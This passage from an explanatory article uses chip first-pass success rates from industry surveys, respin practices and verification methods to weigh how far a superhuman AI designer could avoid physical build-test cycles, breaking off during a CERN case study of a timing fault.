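# What chip first-pass success rates imply for AI-accelerated hardware iteration

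## How does a chip get from design to working silicon?

Engineers usually build, test and correct hardware repeatedly until it works. People who forecast the effects of very capable AI disagree about how much of this repetition a superhuman designer would still need. The strong claim is that its first physical build would work, and the weak claim is that it would need far fewer builds than people do. Much of the argument has concerned molecular machines. A forum post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, rejects the strong claim, arguing that some experiments are needed to learn how the physical world behaves because reasoning can't supply the missing data. Some of the replies lean the other way; one commenter argues that people depend on constant feedback from the world largely because they make so many errors in their heads. *Won’t AIs be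 limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, states the weak claim more fully. It argues that a fast enough thinker can replace many experiments by rereading old data, running tests in parallel, or building a device that works whichever way an open question turns out. It accepts that even such a thinker would sometimes have to wait for results.

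Computer chips provide a way to check both claims. Chip designers may simulate their work more thoroughly before building it than any other engineers, and industry surveys have long counted how often the first version was good enough. Chips also matter directly to the speed of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe a chip technology feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which run more capable AI, which designs better chips. They class this design work as virtual but expect AI to take it over later than software research, partly because hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

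### Specification, code and verification

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, describes thirteen stages between the initial idea and volume production. In practice the stages overlap, and a fault in a late stage often sends engineers back to an early one.

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do and how fast, how much power and silicon area it can use, and what it should cost. Before anyone writes detailed logic, architects divide the chip into blocks and simulate the performance of different arrangements, varying features such as cache sizes and the width of data paths. A computer can check whether an arrangement is likely to meet the targets, but whether the targets were right depends on what customers want and what competitors are selling when the chip arrives, often years later.

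Engineers then write the register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what the chip's digital logic does in each clock cycle. In most large modern chips, about 20–30% of the RTL is new custom work. The rest comes from earlier projects or from outside suppliers such as Arm, which sell blocks they have already checked. A new chip therefore often contains many parts that have been built before, which matters for any comparison with a designer starting from nothing.

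Verification means checking the design before manufacture. Most of it is simulation, in which software runs the RTL while a test program feeds in inputs and compares the outputs with those of a separate reference model. Engineers can't write every test by hand, so they define the legal inputs (valid addresses, well-formed packets) and a tool generates millions of random cases within those limits. A full round of tests on a complex chip can use thousands of processor-core hours. Simulation can run the whole chip design, but it tests only a sample of its possible behaviour.

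Formal verification proves mathematically that a design model has a stated property for all inputs within stated assumptions, or produces a counterexample. For example, an engineer might specify that a handshake signal never stays on for more than three cycles, and the tool searches for any sequence of states that breaks the rule. The method suits control logic, communication protocols and security rules. Proof engines run out of capacity on wide arithmetic circuits, so teams apply formal verification to selected blocks and rely on simulation for the whole design. A proof also covers only the properties engineers specify.

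Emulation runs the design on special reprogrammable hardware. Wong and colleagues put its speed at around 50 MHz, about a thousand times faster than software simulation. By those figures, an hour of work for a 5 GHz processor would take about four days to emulate and more than eleven years to simulate. Emulation is fast enough for teams to start an operating system and test drivers months before the chip exists. SemiWiki reported that engineers in a 2022 industry survey ranked designing and checking hardware and software together as their main reason for using emulators and similar prototypes.

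To decide when to stop testing, teams measure coverage. They check whether the tests have executed every line of code, switched every signal, visited every state and reached the difficult cases engineers listed in advance, such as two simultaneous writes to one address. Once the team has met its coverage goals and no serious known bug remains, it freezes the RTL. In principle, engineers can learn everything about the logic up to this point on a computer, but in practice only the physical chip can run real software at full speed for days.

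### Physical layout and sign-off

A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, which it picks from a library of small ready-made layouts. The library usually comes from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. Other tools then place the gates, wire them together and distribute power and the clock signal. After each major translation, equivalence-checking software proves that the new version computes the same function as the old one, which guards against errors introduced by the tools.

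From here on, the checks depend on the physical behaviour of the foundry's transistors and wires. The foundry describes this behaviour in its process design kit (PDK), a set of models and rules for designers. The earliest versions of a kit are based entirely on simulated transistors and have wide margins of uncertainty. Version 0.5 adds measurements from early test wafers. Version 0.9 contains measured behaviour across the full range of operating conditions, and the foundry has validated its rules against millions of test structures. Designers use version 1.0 for production chips. Intel's customers had version 0.3 of the kit for its 18A process in September 2022, and Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024.

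*Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, argues against hopes of replacing experiment with computation because accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data. For chips, the process design kit (PDK) holds that data. A designer whose chip works the first time on an established process has still relied on many build-test cycles (rounds of making a physical object, testing it and correcting the design) that the foundry ran beforehand. A superhuman designer would also have these measurements for an established process, but not for a new one.

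Sign-off is the last set of checks before release. Software confirms that the layout follows the foundry's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed a thousand pages, and that the wiring matches the intended circuit. It also checks that every signal arrives on time and that the supply voltage stays high enough across the whole chip. The timing checks run many times, covering slow and fast transistors, low and high voltages, and low and high temperatures. A design kit might cover voltages within 10% of a nominal 0.75 volts, and temperatures from 0 to 105°C for consumer goods. A chip that passes sign-off should work if its transistors fall within the modelled range. Engineers learn how the transistors actually behave from finished wafers.

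### Tape-out, manufacture and bring-up

Tape-out is the release of a finished chip design for manufacture, named for the magnetic tape that once carried the design files. Several questions remain open at that point. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* that Nvidia still had to wait for the chips to reach its laboratories before it could confirm their performance, power and cost.

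The next step is making the masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. Software first distorts the patterns to cancel the distortion that light will introduce during printing. The wafers then go through thousands of processing steps, which take months. Computers can predict much of how a pattern will print, but foundries keep adding layout rules for trouble spots they found only in real fabrication data. The factory also has to measure how many chips on a wafer work.

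A bare chip is fragile and its contacts are tiny, so it goes into a package that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. Advanced packages hold several chips side by side or stacked. Designers model the whole assembly's heat and electrical paths before it is built, and engineers later use oscilloscopes to check whether the signals on the real connections are as clean as the models predicted.

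Bring-up is the first laboratory testing of the manufactured chip, including running its software. Some chips do not start at all. When a chip starts but malfunctions, engineers trace the fault through built-in debugging circuits and try to work around it by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. They also run samples hot to weed out parts that would fail early, typically for 72 to 168 hours and for as long as 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft. Before production ramps up, the team tests the chip on complete boards with its drivers and ordinary applications. Manufacturing variation gives copies of the same design different top speeds, so the maker sorts and prices them by speed.

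### First-pass success and respins

First-pass success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. Industry surveys call it first-silicon success, and only 5% of the chip engineers who answered Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported it. Because the standard is commercial, a first version that starts up and runs all its software still counts as a failure if it uses too much power for its market. A version with a logic bug may count as a success if firmware can work around the bug. The first-pass rate therefore differs from the share of first builds that "work" in the plain sense of the strong claim, and a low rate doesn't show how close the failures came to being good enough for production.

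A respin is a corrected version of a chip that needs new masks and another pass through the factory. Respins vary greatly in size, depending on which layers must change. The transistors lie at the bottom, beneath ten to nineteen layers of metal wiring. If different wiring can fix the fault, the foundry keeps the transistor masks and replaces only some of the metal ones. Designers prepare for this by scattering unused gates, called spare cells, across the chip. Lee and Shin (2014), in *Efficient and Low-Cost Metal Revision Techniques for Post Silicon Repair*, point out that changing a few connections to spare cells can fix many small errors. Before ordering new masks, engineers can test the repair on an existing chip by cutting and joining wires with a focused ion beam.

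A deeper fault requires changes to the transistors, and then usually to every layer. The team has to go back through design, verification and layout and buy a full set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process. The first silicon is generally called A0, a version with a metal-only correction A1, and a full revision B0. A chip that needs either correction has missed first-pass success, although an A1 that moved only a few wires is evidence that the design was nearly right, while a B0 often is not. Wong and colleagues write that A0 rarely goes into production.

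### Why chips are a good test case

Engineers designed digital logic to behave like its abstract model, but little other hardware does. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) argues that chip-design methods work because chips process signals, whereas mechanical systems process power. A digital circuit designed for 0 and 5 volts reads anything up to 0.5 volts as 0, so small disturbances don't propagate. A jet engine rotor, however, will explode if it is out of balance by more than about a hundredth of a percent.

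Logic gates also draw almost no power from one another, so a gate behaves the same inside a huge system as it does alone. A turbine and a propeller, by contrast, load each other, so engineers have to test them together. And because digital logic follows Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, designers can often prove that a circuit computes what they intended. Whitney's figures suggest that this saves a lot of labour. About 300 people could take a processor with three million parts to production in three years, while an airliner with as many parts might occupy 5,000 people for five years, nearly thirty times the labour. *Making Nanobots*, which argues the sceptical side, also grants that an experienced engineer has a good chance of designing a circuit board that works first time, because the chips on it behave so predictably when used as specified.

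All this makes chips a favourable case for the strong claim. If first builds of chips often fall short, that counts against the claim more heavily than trouble with engines would, whereas a good record with chips would be only weak evidence about engines. Immature tools would not explain frequent shortfalls well, because chip design software has been around for decades. In 1971 Calma shipped Intel a computer system for editing chip layouts, and the first commercial tool for logic synthesis followed in 1987.

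Whitney says real chips fall short of the ideal. Gates stay independent only while the design rules hold, and the more tightly designers pack hot components together, the more they have to check the system as a whole. He also thought it impossible to verify every function of a complete chip. His example of noise tolerance used 5-volt logic, but modern chips run on less than a volt. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion transistors across twelve logic chips in one package, so the products that matter most to AI probably don't closely match the ideal he described.

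The remaining reason for choosing chips is expense. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts software, where changes are cheap and engineers experiment constantly, with space probes, where a mistake is so costly that people work very hard to get the design right before launch. Chips are closer to space probes, because masks are expensive and each respin adds months. But Wong and colleagues estimate that reaching the AI chip market three months late can cost billions of dollars, and they note that most design teams budget time for several versions from the start. Some respins must therefore happen because a team chose to tape out and find the remaining faults in silicon, though with more time it might have found them on the computer.

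## How often do chips work the first time?

The only figures that cover first-pass success for long enough to show a trend come from a survey of working engineers. Siemens EDA, a chip design software maker formerly called Mentor Graphics, has commissioned the survey since 2007. An outside firm, Wilson Research Group, runs it, and Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, analyses the answers. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* describes the measure as the number of "spins" a project needs between its start and final production. A spin is one pass through the factory, so a chip that needed one respin has had two spins. Answers range from one spin to seven or more, and only a project with one spin counts as a first-pass success.

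### The survey figures

For about twenty years, roughly 30% of chip projects achieved first-pass success, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 12*, the results chapter of the 2022 survey. The rate slipped in 2018, though Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2019) reported that more projects were succeeding on the second spin. First-pass success was 32% in 2020, according to that year's *Part 12*, and fell to 24% in 2022. Siemens reported 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026. The table also lists sample sizes, which for the surveys up to 2020 come from Foster (2020), *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*.

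| Survey | First-pass success | Participants (all chip types) | How Siemens EDA found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 30% | 1,886 | Industry lists |
| 2016 | 33% | 1,738 | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | 1,492 | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 597 | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 | Sample provider |

Many of these participants work on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer can rewire after manufacture. The success rates cover only projects for chips with fixed circuits, which Siemens EDA calls IC/ASIC projects.

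To judge the weak claim, that a superhuman designer would need far fewer builds than people do, we need to know how many builds people need now. The first-pass rate gives only the share of projects that need just one. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a design software company, said of the 2024 survey in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that 50% "do a second round". If he meant that half of all projects finished on their second spin, more than a third needed three or more.

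### Sampling error and the change of method

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question about spins, 5% is 16 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports 0–5% missing answers for most questions and about 10% at worst. Even with 10% missing, the interval hardly changes.

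The 2024 figure is less certain because unusually many people skipped certain questions that year. If 300 of the 597 participants worked on IC/ASIC projects and only half of those answered, the interval around 14.4% would be about 10% to 21%, still above the whole 2026 range. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 2024 to 2026. These two surveys are the most directly comparable because Siemens EDA recruited people in the same way both times and kept the wording of its recurring questions. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people who skipped questions in 2024 may have differed from those who answered, and Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) mentions increased participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators.

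The drop from 2022 to 2024 is much harder to interpret because Siemens EDA changed how it recruited survey participants. Through 2022, it drew them from industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, its own training site. From 2024, it used a firm that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still described a sample built from industry lists, but the later methodology paper dates the switch to 2024 and warns against treating results from before and after it as measurements of the same population.

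Engineers who join a verification training site probably belong to teams that check their designs more carefully than average. Replacing them with a broader group would lower the reported success rate even if the industry hadn't changed. The new method also seems to have reached more people with system-level responsibilities, who may hear about respins that the designer of a single block does not. A similar sampling problem occurred in 2010, when one list dominated the answers and the people on it worked on advanced projects with mature verification. Foster later left that year out of his trends in verification methods.

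Other answers suggest that the participants did change. The share of IC/ASIC projects with at least one embedded processor was 72% in 2016 and 68% in 2020, but Siemens EDA reports 97% for 2026. Chips may have changed that quickly, but a different group of respondents could also produce that jump. The regional mix changed too. India's share of participants fell from 24% in 2020 to 11% in 2024, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

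Part of the decline came before the new method, though. Siemens EDA's *Prologue* to the 2022 results describes a sample drawn from industry lists, as in earlier years. About 820 of the participants in 2020 worked on IC/ASIC projects. If half of the 980 participants in 2022 did too, the fall from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 is about three times its standard error. First-pass success therefore probably fell somewhat before 2024 and again afterwards, but nobody can say how much of the drop between the 2022 and 2024 surveys was real.

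The FPGA results also got worse. The share of projects in which a significant bug reached production rose from 83% in 2020 to 98% in 2026. This is weak confirmation, since Siemens EDA recruited the FPGA engineers through the same new channel.

Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in bad news because it sells verification tools. *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* (Flaherty) quotes a Siemens vice president who cited the 14% figure while presenting a new set of those tools. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (Foster, 2025) ends by recommending the same product. But the company kept its account teams' customer lists out of the earlier samples, published warnings about its own method, and for years reported a flat trend when a falling one would have served it better. Its commercial interest is a better reason to discount the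 alarm in its commentary than to distrust the counts, though outsiders can't check the anonymous answers against company records.

### Needing a respin and not working

Some companies plan an extra spin from the start, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Do Chips Really Work The First Time?* describes. They have an early version of the chip made on a shuttle, a production run that several customers share, and use it to look for faults and get software running. These companies don't regard the planned spin as a failure, but it appears to count as one under Foster's definition because the chip needed more than one spin before final production.

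At a panel discussion reported in *Advanced node Re-spins* (Aycinena, 2014), Hong Hao of Samsung defended this practice. He said that products need their software early, so early silicon is valuable even if it falls short of the product's requirements. Programmers can only use a chip that starts up and runs code, so some chips counted as first-pass failures work well enough to do that.

A foundry can also force a respin. While it is still learning to get enough good chips from a new process, it may add layout rules that require customers to change a finished design. Large chipmakers sometimes plan for as many as four respins, and companies that make advanced chips for their own use budget for them.

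In other cases the count overstates success. Manufacturers often ship chips with long lists of errata, which tell customers what not to do with them. Because a respin costs so much, engineers try hard to find software workarounds for hardware bugs, and a chip with such a workaround can go into production on its first spin. Some companies don't count such faults at all. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* quotes Matt Graham of the design software company Cadence as saying that every systems company has told him at some point, "If we can fix it in software, it's not a bug."

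Some first chips do not work at all. Bernard Murphy, then chief technology officer of the design software firm Atrenta, told Semiconductor Engineering that faults in chips combining analogue and digital circuits can leave the first silicon "dead-on-arrival". The 5% figure does not measure how common such complete failures are.

### How much checking companies choose to do

The survey offers some evidence that how much a team chooses to check a design before tape-out affects whether the chip works the first time. Foster (2015), in *Smaller designs face greater risk of respins*, found that 34% of designs with more than 80 million logic gates achieved first-pass success in the 2014 data, against 27% of those with fewer than 5 million, a statistically significant difference. The teams on small designs were less likely to measure coverage or use randomly generated tests, and they tended to have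 fewer verification engineers per designer. Siemens EDA's *Conclusion* (2017) found that the pattern still held in 2016 and that projects with more mature verification methods were more likely to succeed the first time.

Foster suggested that lighter checking might help explain the gap, but other differences could also contribute. Some large designs consist mainly of existing or purchased blocks, while many small ones are sensors with analogue parts, which are harder to simulate. Even so, if size were the main reason simulation fails, the large designs should have done worse.

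The 2016 analysis also compared respins in projects that followed a safety standard, such as those for aircraft, cars and medical devices, with respins in projects that didn't. Foster concluded that the rigid, structured process these standards require to ensure safety "does not necessarily ensure quality". He added that safety features are often complex and give a team more to verify. The safety-critical chips may therefore have been harder to get right, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra rigour was useless.

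Newcomers may account for some of the recent decline. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands now design the kinds of chips they used to buy, and Foster wrote in 2025 that first-pass success had fallen especially sharply among them. He thinks many underestimate verification at the outset and lack the experience to know which rare cases cause projects to fail. Established teams are stretched as well. Graham said that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people to keep up.

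Managers can also push the rate up. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in 2026 that the company's first silicon, A0, must now go into production. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) quotes the policy that engineers whose chip needs a B0 keep their jobs, while those who need a further revision lose them. Tan said that staff had begun to look harder at bugs and to certify the blocks they reuse before tape-out. If these checks improve Intel's record, the gain will have come from work its engineers could have done earlier without building anything. The record could also improve because frightened teams ship A0 chips with longer lists of errata, and a spin count would look the same either way.

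### Accounts from chip companies

Independent figures are scarce. Semiconductor Engineering found that most of the data it could get was ten years old, and hardly anyone it asked would admit to a respin. The panel that Aycinena covered in 2014 is useful because engineers from four companies answered the question in public, but they were discussing the most advanced processes, while the survey covers all kinds of process.

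Ajat Hukkoo of Broadcom said that developers could expect about 2.5 revisions of a device before it earned any revenue. Hao thought that the first companies on a new process needed at least two or three respins, while later ones might need only one or two. Ashu Bakhle of Intel considered one or two versions with changes to all layers, plus a couple with changes only to the metal layers, economically desirable. *When Developing New Silicon IP, Is First Pass Success Possible?* (Braswell, 2015), by an engineer at the chipmaker Freescale, likewise calls two to three spins or more typical for reaching the intended performance. These accounts are consistent with a survey in which about 30% of projects succeeded the first time, but they provide no independent check on the much lower figures since 2022.

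Luigi Capodieci of GlobalFoundries, a foundry, disagreed with the other panellists. He said that customers should need no respins on its 28-nanometre process, because the process design kit matched the real transistors well. GlobalFoundries had a commercial interest in that claim, and he gave no count of actual respins. He expected more trouble at 20 and 14 nanometres, where the manufacturing methods were new. Hukkoo replied that Broadcom had lost up to a year by adopting immature processes. Capodieci in turn blamed designers who try unfamiliar things on stable processes.

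Both may be right, and if so, a single first-pass rate combines very different projects. A team that reuses familiar blocks on a process the foundry has measured for years can trust its simulations much more than a team that adopts a new process early. AI chip teams are often early adopters because they want the most advanced process available.

### What the rate can show about simulation

Simulation tools improved during the fall from about 30% to 5%, so the fall must reflect harder designs, less experienced or busier teams, different choices about when to tape out, or different people answering the survey. Siemens says that its study does not establish which factors caused the decline. Because such factors can change the success rate so much, it is a poor measure of what simulation could achieve at its best.

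Simulation can miss a fault because the model leaves out something about the real chip, in which case no amount of computing on that model would reveal the problem. It can also miss a fault that is present in the model because nobody ran the test that would have exposed it. A faster or more careful designer could find this second kind without building anything. The spin count includes both kinds, along with planned respins and late specification changes, so 5% is not an estimate of how often a superhuman designer would succeed.

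The rate does suggest that simulation, as professional teams now use it, is not normally enough to produce a chip fit for sale. Even in the better years, about 70% of projects needed another spin. Deliberate early builds explain some of those respins, but the survey's respondents also blame many on flaws in the logic, which teams had tried to find beforehand.

For years, nearly a third of projects went into production with a single build, and about 16 respondents reported the same in 2026. In those cases, the foundry's measurements and the team's own checks provided enough information to get the design right. So not every new chip needs a trial build, at least on a process the foundry already understands. How much this supports the strong claim depends on how much of each successful design had been built before.

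A better survey would ask, for each respin, whether the models available before tape-out could have shown the flaw. The existing survey does ask what kind of flaw caused the respin, which helps because a logic error is much more likely to show up in a model than an unexpected voltage drop on the finished chip.

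## Why do faults get past simulation?

Some faults would show up in simulation if somebody ran the right test or asked the right question before tape-out. Finding these is limited by reasoning, so a superhuman designer could in principle catch them without building anything. Other faults depend on facts nobody has measured yet, such as how a new kind of transistor behaves when hot. Finding these is limited by information, and thinking harder about existing data won't reveal them. How far the strong claim holds for chips depends on how many faults are of each kind.

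Engineers use the term "escape" for a fault that verification missed. An escape can happen because nobody ran the case that triggers the fault, or because the specification was wrong or incomplete. The physical model may also be inaccurate, hardware and software may interact in a way nobody checked, or the design may not tolerate normal manufacturing variation.

### What engineers blame for respins

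The main figures on causes come from Siemens EDA's survey, which lets participants name several causes for one respin. SemiWiki reported that logic flaws accounted for about half of the failures in the 2022 survey, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work).

Analogue circuits work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. In *Analog surges as cause of IC respins*, Dempsey (2020) reported that engineers blamed these circuits for 41% of respins in 2020, almost twice the 2018 share. Safety features contributed to 11% and security features to 10%. According to Clarke, the share for logic errors was steady or falling by 2024, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. Siemens adds firmware, power, clocking and timing to the list for 2026.

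These categories describe where the flaw was, but not why the team missed it. A logic error might come from an untested case, a misread specification or a late change. Siemens EDA asks about causes separately. In 2022, design errors were the leading cause of logic flaws, and participants also often cited changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Schirrmeister told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey were "design errors due to changes in the spec". But Foster's list of answers in the 2020 survey had design errors and specification changes as separate causes, and participants could choose both, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how many respins specification changes caused.

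### Cases nobody ran

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes a fault in a circuit for digital signatures. The circuit should have checked that the numbers in each signature were small enough. A delay in reading from memory made the check skip some of the numbers, so in rare cases the circuit accepted an invalid signature. The circuit passed the standard tests, which compare its outputs with known answers. The fault appeared only during an eight-hour run of deliberately difficult inputs.

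Long runs like that are hard to reproduce before a chip exists. One second of operation on a 2 GHz chip is 2 billion clock cycles, which take about 33 minutes on an emulator running at 1 MHz and 23 days in a simulation running at 1 kHz. Those speeds are cautious round numbers for a large design, and the figures from Wong and colleagues imply about 50 MHz for emulation and 50 kHz for simulation.

| Method | Speed | One second of a 2 GHz chip | A trillion cycles |
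|---|---|---|---|
| Slow simulation | 1 kHz | 23 days | 32 years |
| Faster simulation | 50 kHz | 11 hours | 7.6 months |
| Slow emulator | 1 MHz | 33 minutes | 12 days |
| Faster emulator | 50 MHz | 40 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| The finished chip | 2 GHz | 1 second | 8.3 minutes |

A fast emulator can run a trillion cycles of testing, but that covers only about eight minutes of operation for a 2 GHz chip. Emulating eight hours would take 13 days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips runs more cycles in a day than the emulator could in 10,000 years, so a fault rare enough to escape all this testing could still affect customers every day.

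More computing power helps catch faults because a company can run thousands of short simulations in parallel. It helps less with a fault that appears only after a long run, because each cycle depends on the one before, which makes the run hard to divide among computers. Engineers can sometimes start the simulation just before the point where a fault would appear, but only if they already suspect that fault.

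Reading the code can also reveal faults. *Qihe* (2026) presents a static analyser, which examines RTL without running it. In real projects, it found registers without proper reset logic, which could start up holding the wrong values. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), five commercial language models each carried out 228 reviews of small designs, and none accepted more than four faulty designs as correct. They also rejected many correct designs, so an engineer using them would have to sort real faults from false alarms.

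Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that his staff find faults in error handling on project after project, usually within two or three weeks. He said the designers had run out of time to look for them. Darbari sells this service, but if he is right, a fast designer with ordinary skill would find many of the untested cases.

### How a proof covers every case

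Testing everything is impossible at any speed, even on finished silicon. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A chip that tried 2 billion pairs a second would need about 5 × 10^21 years to try them all, and a billion such chips splitting the work would still need nearly 400 times the age of the universe. Circuits with memory are even harder to test because their behaviour also depends on earlier inputs, so a tester would have to try whole sequences.

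Formal verification avoids this by reasoning about all the inputs together. A simple 64-bit adder is a chain of 64 identical cells. Each cell takes a bit a from one number, a bit b from the other, and a carry c from the cell before it. It produces a sum bit s and a new carry c′. The cell is correct if a + b + c = s + 2c′ for every input, and three input bits give only eight cases to check.

This extends to the whole adder if each cell's equation is multiplied by the place value of its bit (1, 2, 4 and so on) and all 64 equations are added up. Every carry between two cells appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves A + B + c₀ = S + 2⁶⁴c₆₄, where A and B are the two numbers, S is the 64-bit result, and c₀ and c₆₄ are the carries into the first cell and out of the last. Together with this algebra, the eight cases prove that the adder is correct for every input.

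Proof tools automate shortcuts of this kind. If a tool finds that setting a few bits a certain way can never lead to a violation, it can rule out every input with those settings. For rules that must hold over time, a tool can use induction, showing that the rule holds when the chip starts and that no clock cycle can take the chip from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. This proves the rule for runs of any length, which an emulator can only sample.

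The second step often fails at first because the rule doesn't constrain the rest of the chip's state enough. Someone then has to find a stronger rule that implies the original and carries over from one cycle to the next. This takes insight, so a more intelligent designer could prove things that today's teams leave to simulation. Similarly, multipliers are hard to verify because their output bits depend on so many input bits that a multiplier doesn't split into simple cells as neatly as an adder does.

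Clarke reports that, in the 2024 survey, projects using formal verification and other advanced methods needed fewer respins. Teams that use these methods are probably more careful in other ways too, so the methods may explain only part of the difference.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

Formal verification of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that language models can now do much of the work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

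The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude replaced this sampling with proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

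Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why language models are suited to writing proofs. A model may write nonsense, but a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again, so nobody has to trust the model or read millions of lines. The same holds for proofs about chips, so proving properties of RTL should also take less work.

The software results don't fully carry over to chips. "Does not crash" is easy to state and applies to almost any program, but a library could meet that requirement and still return the wrong answer every time. Chips have some similar requirements, such as never freezing. A chip fit for sale also has to compute the right results, and somebody has to specify what those are.

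Proofs about software also rest on the assumption that the hardware works correctly. Anthropic's proofs apply to a mathematical model of a processor that runs Linux and uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another group's proof, which covers a complete Linux program on the more complicated x86 processors. That group worked from machine code so that it wouldn't have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Chip teams can similarly check the gates as well as the RTL, but for any proof they still have to assume that the transistors and wires below the gates behave as the foundry's models predict.

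A missed fault costs far more in a chip than in software, so proofs that take little effort to produce are worth more to chip designers than to software developers, even though they cover less of what can go wrong in a chip.

### Wrong and incomplete specifications

If the specification leaves out something the customer wanted, even a perfect proof will not reveal the omission. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. It describes an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate some software into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The paper calls this an excellent way to find bugs, but says it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

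Writing tests can expose gaps in a specification before manufacture. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026) reports error counts for a sensor chip for ALICE, a particle detector at the CERN laboratory. As the test program for the chip's repeated sensor unit matured, it revealed many errors that engineers traced to undefined or poorly documented specifications. The count rose steadily from August 2024 to February 2025. The verification team grew from the equivalent of one and a half full-time engineers to three. Better reasoning could have found many of these gaps sooner, because the documents already existed.

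The reference model that supplies the expected answers can also be wrong. *VeriSegue* (2026) reports an AI-assisted check of five processor and AI accelerator designs that found 20 previously unknown causes of error. Six were in the reference simulators and their supporting files, and eleven were ordinary bugs in the RTL. Again, the researchers needed no new measurements, because they could compare the RTL with the simulators and then consult the published standards to decide which was right.

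Other specification faults come from missing information, because they depend on what customers and competitors do while the chip is in development. A superhuman designer could ask better questions at the start, but couldn't know about decisions that hadn't been made yet. Designing the chip in weeks instead of years would help indirectly, because the specification would have less time to go out of date.

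### Hardware and software together

Siemens EDA describes how a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, every formal property passes and the software starts up in emulation. Separate teams may have checked the parts under different assumptions, some of which remain unstated until bring-up exposes them.

Darbari gives a simpler reason. Software adds functions that the hardware team may not know about and therefore may not test. Nearly all the IC/ASIC projects in the 2026 survey include a processor, so this can affect almost any chip.

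An accelerator fault in *VeriSegue* shows how much the workload can matter. When the researchers used ordinary text as input, some of the accelerator's calculations overflowed, meaning the results were too large for the space available. One kind of overflow ruined the output of two small language models even at a rate of 0.003%. The realistic data exposed a fault that was already in the RTL, without the need for a new chip, and correcting the RTL removed the overflows.

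Finding faults like this before tape-out is limited by reasoning and computing, as long as the software exists to test with. For AI chips it often doesn't, because AI methods change faster than hardware and customers will run programs that nobody had written at tape-out. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that accelerator workloads also introduce unpredictable behaviour that engineers don't know how to describe precisely. An AI that designed the chip and wrote its software would at least avoid misunderstandings between hardware and software teams. It could also restrict the software to functions it had checked, but customers would then get a less flexible product.

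### When the model misdescribes the physics

The most detailed account of a physical escape comes from CERN. In *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar*, Ashmanskas, Botte and colleagues (2026) investigated a chip that reads signals from silicon sensors in ATLAS, another CERN detector. They expected about 90% of the chips on each wafer to work, but in early 2022 the yield on one wafer was as low as 2%.

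The failing chips sent correctly formatted data with some wrong bits, and the errors changed position when engineers repeated the same test. The chips mostly worked at 1.5 volts but failed at the intended 1.2 volts. Because the logic is the same at any voltage, this pointed to a timing problem. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, and some signals were reaching the memory blocks too late.

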